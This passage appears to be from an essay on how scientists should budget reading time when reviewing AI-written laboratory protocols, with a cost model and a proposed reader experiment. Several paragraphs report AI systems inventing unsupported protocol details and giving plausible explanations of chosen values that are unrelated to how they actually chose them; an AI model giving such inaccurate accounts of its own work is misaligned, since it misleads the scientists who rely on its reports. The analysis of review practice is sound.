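Programmers can often compile and test code within minutes, whereas testing a protocol uses up reagents and may take days. Simulation can catch some errors without a laboratory run. The simulated laboratory in *PRISM* detects colliding robots, missing plates and positions that an arm can't reach. It does not model liquids, chemical reactions or living cells, so a researcher still checks the science. The researcher does this after the simulation because an AI model may damage the experiment while repairing a physical error.

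Protocols have no cheap test, which is a reason to read them more slowly than code. A missed defect costs more, and in the cost models the best reading speed falls as that cost rises. Scientists also get later and less reliable feedback than code reviewers on what they missed, which probably makes it harder to learn from their reviews.

A missing step differs from most other defects because it leaves nothing on the page to notice. If a protocol omits the instruction to mix the dye before drawing it up, looking longer at the neighbouring steps helps only a reader who asks what should come between them. Automatic checkers have similar trouble. Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *BioPRM*, trained an AI model to find faulty steps in biology protocols. It was worst at diagnosing steps that relied on something no earlier step had provided or that was no longer available, and it flagged and correctly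 labelled only 49% of these. Before opening the protocol, a scientist could try listing the stages the experiment needs, so that a missing one shows up as an item with no match.

Delocalised defects look more alike in code and protocols, since both define quantities early and use them much later. A longer protocol can contain more of these defects because more pairs of steps could conflict. Thirty steps form 435 pairs, while 240 steps form 28,680, about 66 times as many for eight times the steps. The steps in most pairs are unrelated, so the number of conflicts need not rise that fast. But if it rises faster than the number of steps, spending the same time on each step won't keep the yield constant.

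### What machines get wrong

Most of the errors planted in the code experiments were slips such as swapped values or a wrong condition, but AI systems may make a different mix of errors. *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (2026) analyses 100 attempts by ten AI systems to reconstruct common protocols for genetic sequencing. Of these, 88 left out information that the systems could have recovered, 77 added something without support, and only 24 had a wrong operation or target. The systems were reconstructing known procedures, not writing new ones, and the analysis counted disagreements with a single reference version. It also had no human comparison, so people might leave out just as much. Reviewers of machine-written protocols should probably still expect many omissions, which are hard to see, and many invented details, which may fit their surroundings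 well.

AI-written protocols may also have far fewer defects than the invented assay, which has one in 15 steps. The 35 colour-mixing trials by Angelopoulos and colleagues produced about 245 tasks, and the only defect in the protocols themselves was the forgotten beaker. That rate is optimistic for general use, because the laboratory was simulated and its software described the available tasks in advance. If real rates come close to it, reviewers will rarely encounter a defect, and the prevalence effect could make them miss a larger share of those present.

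A scientist who doubts a value in a colleague's protocol can ask where it came from. An AI system can answer the same question, but its explanation may be plausible yet unrelated to how it chose the value. Qiu and colleagues address this by linking each step to passages in a published source. Fixed rules then check the draft for missing or reordered steps and inconsistent numbers. The links should help most with catching invented values, which have no source passage. They are less useful for judging whether a value suits the new experiment, since an incubation time copied correctly from a paper on mouse cells may be wrong for human cells.

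### Whether reading time keeps up

At the software company that set out to double its output, each reviewer's load doubled while the number of changes the median reviewer commented on stayed flat. He et al. also compared AI-labelled changes with others of similar size by the same author in the same month. After the company introduced the target, the AI-labelled changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end. Elapsed time doesn't directly measure reading time, but reviewers don't seem to have rushed AI-written changes in particular.

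Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. Most respondents to the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said that AI had increased the number of pull requests, and 25.9% called low-effort AI submissions by newcomers a major problem.

A laboratory's capacity to run protocols limits how many it needs to review. Software companies lack this limit because merging a code change takes almost no resources, whereas running a protocol occupies instruments and uses up materials. A laboratory that can run only two long protocols a day needs to approve no more than two a day, however many an AI system writes. It may also use the same protocol repeatedly, so eight hours of review for a protocol that runs 40 times comes to 12 minutes a run. Reviewers are therefore most likely to run short of reading time in highly automated laboratories that run many different protocols once each.

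### A reading budget for the 240-step assay

The search formula can be used to estimate roughly how many defects a laboratory will find in a given reading time. The numbers in the table are illustrative. They are calculated by assuming that the assay has 16 equally difficult defects spread evenly over its 240 steps, that a reader finds 60% of them at two minutes a step, and that readers don't tire. The 40 most critical steps are those where a mistake would do the most damage, for example because they use a scarce reagent.

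| Plan | Hours of reading | Defects found by reading | Defects escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader for an hour | 1 | 1.7 | 14.3 |
| Two readers for an hour each | 2 | 3.3 | 12.7 |
| One reader for eight separate hours | 8 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Automatic check removes half the defects, then one reader for an hour | 1 | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| Automatic check removes half the defects, then one reader for eight hours | 8 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
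| One reader for an hour on the 40 costliest steps | 1 | 1.3 | 14.7 |

In this model, removing half the defects automatically has about the same effect as six hours of reading, so an automatic check that does this, followed by one hour of reading, works almost as well as eight hours of reading without the check.

An hour spent on the 40 steps where a defect would do the most harm finds fewer defects overall than an hour spread over the whole protocol, but it finds about half of the defects in those steps instead of 11%. Focusing on those steps is the better use of the hour if a defect in one of them does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a defect elsewhere.

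The cost of escaped defects also determines how long to read. If H is the number of hours one person reads and T is the extra work, in hours, that each escaped defect causes, then

total cost = H + 16 × T × exp(−27.5 × H / 240)

The total time spent on reading and later work is lowest when another hour of reading would save one hour of later work. Reading for one hour is best only if each escaped defect adds about 37 minutes of later work, and reading for eight hours is best if each adds about 82 minutes. If each escaped defect adds two working days (16 hours), the best reading time is about 29 hours. The best reading time also depends heavily on the number of defects. If the protocol had one defect instead of 16, eight hours would be best only if that defect added about 22 hours of later work.

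Adding up the costs in this way may be wrong, because a single defect can ruin a run. Finding 9.6 of the 16 defects then does little to help the first run succeed. After eight hours of reading, the chance that the reader has found all 16 is about 1 in 3,500. An even chance of finding them all would require about a 96% chance of finding each one, which takes 28 hours of reading under these generous assumptions. Reading alone is a poor way to fix a protocol with that many serious defects, and it would make more sense to send it back for rewriting after finding the first few.

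Reading ten such protocols a day at the slow rate would take 80 hours, the whole working day of ten scientists. A laboratory with eight reading hours could give each protocol 48 minutes and find about 14 of the 160 defects. If it spent all eight hours on one protocol, it would find 9.6. Dividing the time finds more defects, but the laboratory would then run all ten protocols with an average of 14.6 undetected defects each. If nine of them can wait, the laboratory does better to read one carefully and run only that one.

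### How well the evidence supports each option

Allowing more time per step has the best support, because both the programmers' logs and the experiment with hurried radiologists measured it fairly directly. Splitting the eight hours into separate sittings is more of a precaution, because the evidence is mixed. Detection changed little over the course of 200 mammograms, but bowel scans read later in the day led to fewer confirmed polyps.

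The case for a daily limit is correspondingly weaker, and none of the research on images or code gives a number for protocols. A limit could still be useful because, once the day's reading hours run out, the remaining protocols would have to wait and reviewers would not be tempted to approve them quickly.

The budget counts a second reader the same as a second hour, but the trial at Lucent found no significant benefit from larger teams. A second reader is easier to justify if they have a different job, such as an engineer who recalculates every volume while a biologist checks the science.

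Automatic checks have shown promising results on short texts. The test by Shao and colleagues is especially relevant because about half of its 2,649 protocols were sound. Their checker flagged 70% of the faulty steps and 1.6% of the sound ones. At the same rates, it would flag about 11 of the assay's 16 faulty steps and four of its 224 sound ones, and a scientist could examine all the flagged steps in half an hour. If the assay had only one defect, the checker would have a 70% chance of flagging it but would also raise about four false alarms, so the scientist might get used to dismissing its flags.

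These rates may not hold for the assay, because the test protocols had no more than seven steps and AI models helped create the errors in them. If a laboratory ran the assay through the checker seven steps at a time, the sample count in step 4 and the buffer volume in step 200 would never appear in the same batch. Shao and colleagues also did not treat an unspecified value as an error in itself, so the checker might not flag a medium change that lacks a volume.

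McCann argues that automating some checks reduces the time people spend on those kinds of defect. However, *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* reports that maintainers' overall workload rose after their software projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. Part of the reason may be that contributors then submitted more changes. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid, which adds to their work. LabCompiler, by Li and colleagues, could make this checking quicker because it records the problem, the evidence and the correction for each repair, so a scientist can examine the repairs without searching the whole text for them.

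The case for reading only the costliest steps rests mainly on the cost argument. The same survey found that 25% of developers use AI to decide which changes deserve their attention, but this shows only that the approach is popular. Choosing the steps is the difficult part. Many expensive steps depend on the sample count in step 4, even though it uses no reagents and looks harmless. A sensible selection would include any step that supplies a number or material to a costly one, which could make the list much longer than 40 steps.

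A laboratory could measure its reviewers' yield, the share of defects they catch, by planting defects in protocols, much as airport software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images. This would not necessarily raise the yield. If the laboratory planted one defect in each of ten protocols a day, it would need about two working weeks to estimate its average yield to within ten percentage points. Estimating one scientist's yield would take longer. Software would also have to restore the original text before anyone used the protocol in an experiment, since reviewers will miss some of the planted defects.

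A small trial run is the nearest equivalent to testing a program. Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, an article from a laboratory-software company, describes how scientists get a published protocol to work through repeated trial and error, adjusting it to their instruments, reagents and timings. This is evidence that the practice is common, but not of how many errors it catches. A trial can reveal problems that readers wouldn't know to look for, but it can miss defects that depend on scale. For example, the assay's 6 ml of buffer would be more than enough for a trial with two samples in six wells, but too little for the full run with 72 wells. Checking the arithmetic in the written protocol would reveal the shortage before either run.

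Reading a protocol and doing a trial run probably work better together than either does alone, because in the railway-signal experiment, people who read the program and people who ran it tended to miss different faults. When a trial fails, the scientist still has to find the cause, and the low scores in the troubleshooting test suggest that this can be hard.

### An experiment to measure the curve for protocols

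Researchers could measure how yield depends on reading speed and length by giving scientists protocols with known defects. To separate the effect of length from that of fatigue, they could write a 240-step protocol in eight parts, each of which works as a protocol on its own. Half the readers would get the full protocol, and the other half would get the eight parts as unrelated tasks. Both groups would read the same number of steps in the same amount of time, over eight sittings on different days. If readers of the full protocol found fewer of the same defects, length itself would be the likely cause.

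The researchers would also randomly assign a time per step of 15 seconds, one minute or two minutes. The eight sittings would then take one, four or eight hours in total. Some readers will finish early or let their attention wander, so the software should record how long each part stays on screen. The main comparison should still be between the assigned times.

The researchers could plant defects using the rules that Li and colleagues followed for their test cases. Each alteration changed one thing, left unrelated text alone and kept the result plausible, and biologists reviewed a sample. The set should include all four kinds of defect that Li and colleagues used. The researchers would report conflicts between parts of the protocol separately, since only the long protocol can contain them. A cheap assay with food colouring would let them run every altered version and confirm that the defect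 spoils the result.

Some protocols should be sound, and readers shouldn't know how many. Otherwise, a reader could get a perfect yield by objecting to every step. The researchers would count each objection to a sound step as a false alarm, and could then also tell whether slower readers distinguish defects better or simply object more. Adding harmless changes to the protocols would make the test stricter. BioLP-bench, a test for AI models described in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), already works this way. Models have to identify the mistake that would make an experiment fail and ignore changes that don't affect the outcome.

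The experiment would be large but not unreasonable. If each reader's text has eight planted defects, researchers would need about 37 readers at each speed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between yields of 45% and 60%. This allows for moderate differences between readers (a correlation of 0.1 between one person's results). The three speeds would require 111 readers and 481 hours of reading, plus extra readers for long protocols with no defects.

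One assay can't represent all of laboratory science, so later rounds should use other methods. *BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a large-scale benchmark for biological protocols, could supply material. Later rounds should also include errors that AI systems made without being prompted to, found through careful expert review and bench runs.

If scientists resembled the reader in the budget, their yields at the three speeds would be about 11%, 37% and 60%. An experiment of this size would easily detect the differences between speeds. If half the defects were easy and half hard, as in the earlier example, the yields would be about 15%, 42% and 60%. Distinguishing these two sets of yields would take several times as many readers.
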